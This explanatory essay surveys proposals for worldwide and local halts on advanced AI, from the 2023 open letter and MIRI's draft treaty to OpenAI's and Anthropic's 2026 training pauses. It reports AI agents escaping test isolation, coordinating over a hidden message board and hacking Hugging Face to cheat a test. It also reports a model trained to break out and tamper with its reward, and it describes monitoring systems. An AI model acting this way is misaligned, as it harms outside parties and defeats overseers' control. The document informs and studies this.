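# Worldwide and local moratoria on advanced AI, and what AI developers say about them

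## What a moratorium would stop, and whom it would bind

A moratorium on advanced AI, also called a pause or a halt, would stop the development of AI systems beyond a stated level for a fixed or indefinite period. Systems already in use would mostly stay in use. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on technological risk, used an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to ask every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for at least six months. No laboratory did. The debate revived in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing attacked another company's computers. Developers were also reporting that AI was doing more of the work of building AI.

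Much of the disagreement turns on who would have to stop. A halt that binds every company and country able to build the systems in question has different effects from one that a single company keeps while its rivals go on, and a person can sensibly favour one and oppose the other. (The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress has debated is a different thing, a freeze on state AI laws.)

### Where a halt can take effect

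The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages of developing a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers first gather and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a model with broad knowledge that developers have not yet adapted to a particular job.

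Developers use post-training to adapt the model to its intended uses. The most important method for this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often check the results automatically. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model does what they want, then build it into a product and release it to their own staff or to the public.

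Pretraining is the natural stage to restrict, because it is so large and expensive that outsiders might notice it. Its size is usually measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough that developers could not repeat some recent training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much compute by the paper's estimate.

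A fixed compute limit would allow steadily stronger models, though, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations every year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as training. A rule that covered only pretraining would also miss gains from post-training and from giving a finished model more compute while it works on a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress has come increasingly from these two sources since early 2025.

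A halt can also apply to reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI stopped for two weeks in the summer of 2026, or only to release. A halt on release alone is the weakest version because the company still has the model and can use it internally, including to help design the next one.

### Kinds of halt, and two things that are not halts

A worldwide halt binds every company and country able to build the systems it covers. For example, the draft treaty is meant to create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would bring in everyone else or, if necessary, suppress them. A local halt covers only a company, a country or a group of allies, while others may continue. OpenAI's two-week stop, which it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was local.

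A conditional halt is a promise to stop if a stated event occurs. The event can be a sign of danger. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The event can also be a matching move by rivals. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That statement is also conditional, though "would expect to" is weaker than a promise.

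Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would spend longer making each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

A ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, specifies what to avoid but leaves open which activities have to stop. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, now with some 134,000 signatures, calling for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Someone could sign it and still want companies to release new models next year. The ban is hard to turn into a rule because nobody knows how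 large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. A rule with a margin of safety would have to set the limit well below superintelligence, and the ban would then resemble a halt on frontier training. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as a way to put the statement into practice.

### The 2023 letter

The letter came out about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model. It called for all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. During the pause, they would write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Work on existing systems could continue.

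More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The count later passed 30,000, but the most important signatures were missing. Charles Mallows, in *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won't stop the race*, pointed out that nobody from OpenAI and no top executive of Microsoft or Google DeepMind had signed. He also noted that a company that complied could fall permanently behind others that ignored the request.

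The proposed worldwide halt would have held back very few developers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors", and in March 2023 only OpenAI had publicly shown a model at GPT-4's level. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI, took the company to be the main target. Every other laboratory could have obeyed the letter and kept training models up to GPT-4's level. The letter would therefore have bound only OpenAI and any laboratory that would otherwise have overtaken GPT-4 within the six months. The obvious candidate was Google, which was building its Gemini model.

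The organisers argued that six months is too short for rivals to catch up. That is plausible, but only if the halt is short, and many who signed wanted a longer one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. On those figures, how long a halt can last before the leader loses its place depends almost entirely on who else has joined.

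Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the following six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). The same article reported that Google expected to have Gemini ready later that year. OpenAI, the company the letter would mainly have bound, was therefore by its own account not about to do what the letter would have forbidden, though this should not be read as compliance.

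Even people alarmed about AI came to think the six-month pause was badly designed. The blog essay *Pause For Thought* reviews a debate among such people later in 2023, whose organisers could not find a participant to defend a simple six-month pause. Most assumed that companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. Aaronson had asked at the outset why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years. He had also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, which is still a hard question for any proposal without a fixed end date.

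Looking back, Amodei argues that there was nothing useful to do with the time a pause in 2023 would have provided. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he thinks studying them for the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had come to support slowing down because of an incident at OpenAI and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI.

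### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. An internal research model that the company never meant to release was behind most of what followed. Each agent, a copy of a model working alone over many steps, had to find a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, in most cases with no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents ran without all the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products.

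The agents got around the isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they turned a piece of shared internal software into a message board, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. They took control of servers at one of those companies, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

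Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and they seem to have done so to cheat on a test. No OpenAI model had yet solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that came up on the message board were from that group. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on because they had read the test's published code and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answer. Some agents saw what was going on and declined to join in.

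It is debatable how much this supports a halt. OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It later concluded that the monitoring system it was using by late August, revised since the attack, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One of the company's teams had also seen signs of the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of their significance. On one reading, OpenAI's monitoring and internal communication failed, and the remedy is to fix them. Amodei grants that the damage was small, but his main concern is that more capable agents with the same disposition could do catastrophic harm. He worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

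The incident counts fairly clearly against a moratorium on releasing new models. All of this happened during internal testing, so such a moratorium would not have prevented any of it.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which it called a "warning shot", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Because the statement requests only the option to slow down, someone who opposes a halt today could still sign it. The attack added to earlier pressure, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces to April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased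 model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

### AI that builds AI

The employees' statement, which the blogger Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens with a different worry, that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The full form of such automation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and people have called the result an "intelligence explosion" ever since.

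The mechanism is a feedback loop. Researchers choose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results. If a model does part of this work faster than they can, the next model arrives sooner and, being more capable, can do more of the work. If a model did all of it, the supply of compute would limit progress, rather than the number or speed of human researchers.

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on its use of AI to develop AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small model's training code, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

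The models' research judgement lagged behind. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A Claude model grading the answers preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The need for people to review all that code also creates bottlenecks. Anthropic sells the product it is describing, and one academic quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI* saw some marketing in its account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The figures show that AI had taken over much of the labour of AI research by mid-2026, but they don't show when it will take over the direction.

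In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By September, Amodei was writing that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation.

The difficulty for a moratorium is lead time. Anthropic observed that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build their inspection systems and the trust behind them, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. If Clark's forecast is right, there are about two years to negotiate a worldwide halt and put it into force before that point.

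## The case for a worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit behind the draft treaty, makes the most developed case for a worldwide halt. MIRI spent two decades on the theory of alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. Since 2023 it has worked mostly on policy and communications. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough.

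### The argument

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A misaligned one would endanger everyone, no matter who built it. So a halt protects people only if it binds everyone able to build a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues defend the claim about alignment by pointing to how developers make these systems. A training algorithm sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also keep failing at problems that should be easier. Users can still trick models into producing things the developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test are a later and larger example of this kind of failure.

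People can live with such flaws while the systems are weak. MIRI worries that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that nobody can recover from a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in March 2023 that humanity normally learns by failing and trying again, but that nobody would be left to try again after a first failure with superhuman intelligence.

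There is good evidence that current methods leave unintended flaws, but the step from those flaws to extinction is much more speculative. MIRI holds that extinction is the default result of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who also believe this, argue that even a 10% chance would be reason enough to stop, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion about something nobody has observed. Still, someone who finds MIRI far too gloomy could accept the 10% argument, although the downsides of a halt would then be a stronger reason against it.

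In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said a treaty has to cover the whole world because a misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone, including countries that chose not to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. On MIRI's view, a treaty on superintelligence would have to be more effective than that, because a single exception would defeat it.

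If three more months of work would solve alignment, the United States could use half of its estimated six-month lead over China to do that work and still build advanced AI first. But MIRI thinks the work will take far longer than any lead. Yudkowsky estimated in 2023 that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take 30 years or more. So people who disagree about how much a local halt is worth may be disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

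### The draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus and could admit others later. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the arrangement to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

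Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, proposed something closer to the United Nations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, other countries would take turns in the remaining ten, and a majority could settle most questions. The version led by two powers better reflects who builds frontier AI, but either power could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites, and its rival would then have to rely on spying.

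Both drafts use the same limits on training and chips:

| Activity | Rule in the 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other training run above 10²² operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
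| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Older models have a separate limit because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations. Many of these are free to download and nobody can recall them, but a treaty could still stop people from making them much stronger. The chip limit is based on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared set could train small models, but training a banned one would be very slow.

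Compute limits alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is below the level at which the draft requires any approval, and the same sixteen chips could do it in about three days. The estimate dates from 2024, before AI did much of the work of AI research, so the requirement may now be falling faster. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth.

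The draft therefore restricts research, though it concedes that this is "normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only those.

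Much AI use and research would continue under a halt. Ordinary users could keep using existing chatbots, and would mainly notice that they had stopped improving. Companies would keep their chips, though they might have to move smaller clusters into shared facilities. Research on AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, would remain legal. The technical body could also permit training runs above the main limit for things like self-driving cars.

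Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty, although those countries could still rent monitored computing from a member. If credible evidence showed that someone, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain a possible target.

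The threat of force against countries that have not joined the treaty is the hardest part of the proposal to accept, and it follows directly from the argument. If one exception is enough for disaster, the treaty has to bind countries that never agreed to it. Most arms treaties leave such threats unspoken, but the authors think stating the threat makes it a better deterrent. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, while cautioning that a precedent shows only that governments are willing to do something, not that it works.

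### How long it could hold

The agreement has no end date. Its proponents want it to last for decades if necessary, but they are not confident that it would. A country outside the coalition might succeed in building superintelligence, or a member government might run a secret project. World leaders could then have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also find an approach that needs few specialised chips, which the treaty would do little to prevent.

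The November 2025 proposal described its plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away, but said that delay could ruin it. One of its assumptions already looks doubtful. The draft lets people keep running old models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Once a model can substantially automate AI research, the proposal says, a treaty has to control what people use AI for as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive monitoring. By mid-2026 AI was already doing much of the labour of AI research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict the use of the newest models, or at least monitor it closely. This strengthens the case for acting soon but makes it harder to promise that a halt would leave existing AI alone.

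There was no political will for the agreement when its authors wrote it, as they acknowledge. They sketch a slower route, in which the United States and China first exchange information about their data centres and most powerful systems, then give notice of large training runs, then test ways of checking each other, and only then agree to limits. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps that merely preserve the option to stop, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

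### Wider calls for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is much easier to sign. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and its only conditions for lifting the ban are that scientists widely agree the work will be safe and controllable and that the public strongly supports it. It doesn't include a compute limit, enforcement or a minimum length, and it doesn't say that the ban has to be worldwide.

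That brevity probably explains the range of people who signed. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and judged this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and they succeeded. But the signatures are poor evidence of support for anything like MIRI's treaty, since a signatory may never have considered air strikes on data centres or a ban on chip research. In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel in Britain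 and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, proposes an agreement among all UN member states and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (PauseAI, 2024). The agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. Nobody could train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee that it was safe. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (values set during training), used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

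PauseAI's compute limit is ten times looser than MIRI's, and its test of expected ability is meant to catch capable models trained below that limit. But regulators would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly, but they settled for a compute limit because nobody can make such predictions with confidence. PauseAI also recognized the problem of improving algorithms, and suggests that governments consider limits on publishing them and on advances in hardware.

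PauseAI supports local halts more than MIRI does. It wants individual countries to pause now, especially the United States or California, because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it also wants a treaty, because it does not expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long unless the others stop too.

### What the time would be for

People who want a halt disagree about what should happen during it. *Pause For Thought* describes a similar disagreement in the 2023 debate over what a pause meant. Scher and colleagues would use the time mainly for alignment research, but also for work on unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest several possible conditions for resuming, including a research field with years of success on alignment problems, established agreement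 that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

One objection is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but they reply that early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem, and that any system that was clever enough would be dangerous. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have no reliable way to tell whether an AI's alignment proposal is safe or effective, and so no way to train an AI to produce good ones.

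They are nearly as pessimistic about human researchers. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are not yet capable enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that they have one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves about turning lead into gold. So they would use the halt to make people smarter. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would start with ordinary human motives and would then need years or decades to work on alignment.

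Greater intelligence may not cure overconfidence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that brilliant scientists cling to pet theories too, but they place their hope in a level of ability that nobody has ever observed. They call the plan's success very uncertain and recommend pursuing several other paths alongside it that don't rely on AI. They also admit that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, and would guard against this by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in well-designed institutions.

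PauseAI has the strictest condition for resuming. *Mitigating pause failures* suggests restarting development when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI, and PauseAI's main proposal accepts that this may never happen. Safety research would continue during the pause, and PauseAI's proposed international agency would meet regularly to discuss its progress. PauseAI would also require strong democratic control over even a safe system, which is similar to the Statement's requirement of public support.

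These differences would matter a great deal. Suppose researchers found an alignment method that passed every test for ten years. That might satisfy Scher and colleagues. It would meet the Statement's conditions if most scientists were convinced and the public agreed, but it would fall short of the proof that PauseAI asks for. Yudkowsky and Soares would want to know whether the people running the tests could spot a mistake.

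### Getting out again

The most common objection to a worldwide halt is that nobody has a plan for resuming development. Without one, a halt may slowly fail until somebody reckless builds superintelligence, or it may become a permanent ban that gives up everything AI could have done for people. Some supporters of a halt accept part of this criticism. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, prefer a halt to every alternative they consider, but list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

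Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a ban can't last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. Human enhancement is their leading candidate for a way out before then, but they argue that halting AI first matters more than which way out people choose. In their view, making people smarter than Einstein would not save anyone from a superintelligence built in 2028, and it could not keep pace with an arms race. People who disagree about enhancement, or who think it should be illegal, can therefore still agree to a halt now and debate enhancement once the immediate danger has passed.

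This is a fairly convincing reason to stop if you accept the argument about risk, because someone who expects disaster from carrying on doesn't need an exit plan before stopping. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a halt will erode over time. If enhancement means altering embryos, the new researchers will need about two decades to grow up, and a compute limit without an effective research ban could become nearly useless in five years. The plan therefore depends on governments suppressing AI research for more than a generation in every country that matters.

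## The case for halting alone, and the objection that others catch up

A company can stop training immediately without a treaty, and a government can order the companies on its territory to stop. Others may continue, so the value of a local halt depends on its purpose. Its defenders have several purposes, and a halt that serves one may be useless for another.

### Why anyone would stop alone

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways for a single developer to hold back. It can "burn a lead" by slowing down while it is far enough ahead that nobody overtakes it, or "drop out of the race" by slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it.

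Burning a lead is the less controversial of the two options. The developer uses the time it is ahead to work on safety and still reaches the next level of capability first. This requires a lead, a fair idea of how long it is, and safety problems that the developer can solve in that time. Carlsmith warns that there may be little time to use if everyone is racing, even if some developers race only to get a lead they can burn. Developers also can't see each other's unreleased models, so a company that believes it is three months ahead may be wrong.

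A company might drop out of the race because it believes it shouldn't take part in destroying humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. Evidence that rivals won't follow is no objection to this view, but the view does assume that it matters who causes a catastrophe as well as whether one happens. For someone who cares only about the outcome, the company should leave only if that makes catastrophe less likely, and it may not if the company was the most careful one in the race. On the other hand, Carlsmith mentions that each departure slightly reduces the pressure on those who remain.

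A halt can also be a warning. Companies often publish essays about danger, but a halt is more believable because it costs them money. For the warning to work, outsiders must be able to check that the company has stopped, and they must believe it stopped because of danger and not because a training run went badly. Some of the people who hear the warning, such as rival executives or legislators, must also be able to act on it.

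Carlsmith also describes developers who follow the policy they hope everyone in their position would follow, without expecting that everyone will. Unlike a warning, which fails if nobody heeds it, a good rule may be worth following alone. But it has to be a rule that others could adopt. Rivals could copy a company's rule to stop when a model passes a published test and resume once published safeguards are in place, but they couldn't copy a decision to stop because its executives are uneasy.

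Finally, a halt frees people and chips for safety work, though this is the easiest of these purposes to achieve without a full halt. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A company that drops out for good could move even more of its staff to safety, but only for as long as it could pay them, and they would increasingly be studying models behind the frontier.

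### What a three-month lead can buy

The usual objection to halting alone is that if the careful developers stop, the least careful take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how long the halt lasts.

Suppose a careful company is three months ahead, meaning its nearest rival needs three months to reach the company's current level. Suppose also that the rival keeps working at the same speed, and that the company resumes its old speed after the halt.

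Suppose a careful company leads a less careful rival by three months. If the company halts for two months, it restarts one month ahead and still makes the next advance, two months later than it would have. If it halts for six months, the rival catches up after three and is three months ahead by the time the company restarts. The world gets only three months of delay, because after that the rival sets the pace and will be the first to reach every new and more dangerous level.

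| Length of the halt | Delay to the next advance | Company's position when it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months | Level |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |

Halting alone delays advanced AI by the length of the halt or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. With a three-month lead, a six-month halt uses up the lead in the first three months and leaves the halting party behind in the last three, so the second half needs a different justification from the first. Someone can therefore consistently support a two-month halt and oppose a six-month one.

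The example leaves out some factors that would change the numbers. A company that stops only its largest runs, while research continues, loses less than a month of progress for each month of halt. If AI is speeding up research, a halt could use up more of the lead. Say the rival's research speed doubles after one month. The rival then does the remaining two months of work in one and catches up just as the two-month halt ends. The careful company has no margin left for the next, more dangerous model. That is a reason to save a lead until the risks are greater, although a company that waits may lose its lead anyway.

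The objection also assumes that the company that stops is more careful than the one that overtakes it. If the two are equally careful, the change of leader hurts the company that stopped and its investors but does little harm to anyone else. Several developers can each believe they are the careful one and use the same argument to keep going.

There is some evidence that a two-month halt is long enough to be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and the programs that grade them) for roughly a month. It was producing these environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze its staff flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or graders that a model could cheat.

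To find out what such flaws do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to break out of its isolated computer, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward to get a better score. The same model before this training did nothing as bad. This evidence comes from the company's own simulations, but it fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It suggests that a few weeks spent repairing training tasks can reduce one dangerous kind of behaviour, but not that a few weeks would solve alignment for a superintelligence. People who think that problem needs decades will see little value in a three-month lead.

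### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. The two main reasons it gave were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI says that right after the attack, it stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause was over by the time of the announcement, but the largest reinforcement learning run the company had planned was still on hold, with no restart date.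 OpenAI wanted to see more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first. A significant number of other jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. The company had stopped only one stage of training for some of its models, which is much less than the moratorium the 2023 letter asked for.

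OpenAI used the time partly to build a new monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and whatever reasoning is visible. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August it has had to cover every use of Astra with tools.

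This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Heath (2026), a technology journalist, called it a substantial tax on compute but noted that it doesn't apply to everything OpenAI runs internally. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, without giving a figure. Outside experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the attack, a tiny amount for a company its size. The research delays and the permanent cost of monitoring probably matter much more.

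Altman presented the halt as a step OpenAI would take without waiting for others. In a statement reprinted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, he wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it too had paused some reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. Anthropic attributed the pause to its own incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems or taken other unauthorised actions online during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that some people in the industry attributed both companies' pauses to the employees' statement on pacing. That may be partly true, but each company also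 had an urgent problem to fix.

Meta continued its AI work. On 10 August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on how the United States could win the race with China, and the company released Glimmer, a model that anyone can download. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) quoted him as wanting to distribute superintelligence widely "rather than centralizing" it. He also wanted the government to remove hurdles for American open models. By late September Meta's Muse assistant had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost's *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙* (roughly, "OpenAI brakes, Meta speeds"). The August halt does not explain this change, since OpenAI had never stopped work on its consumer products.

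Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a yellow flag period in a motor race, when every driver has to slow down. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do this, so nothing stopped one from overtaking another.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown. The company told reporters that it had built Astra with its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run on hold in August was a planned run and may have been for a later model, so Astra's release doesn't mean that run had restarted.

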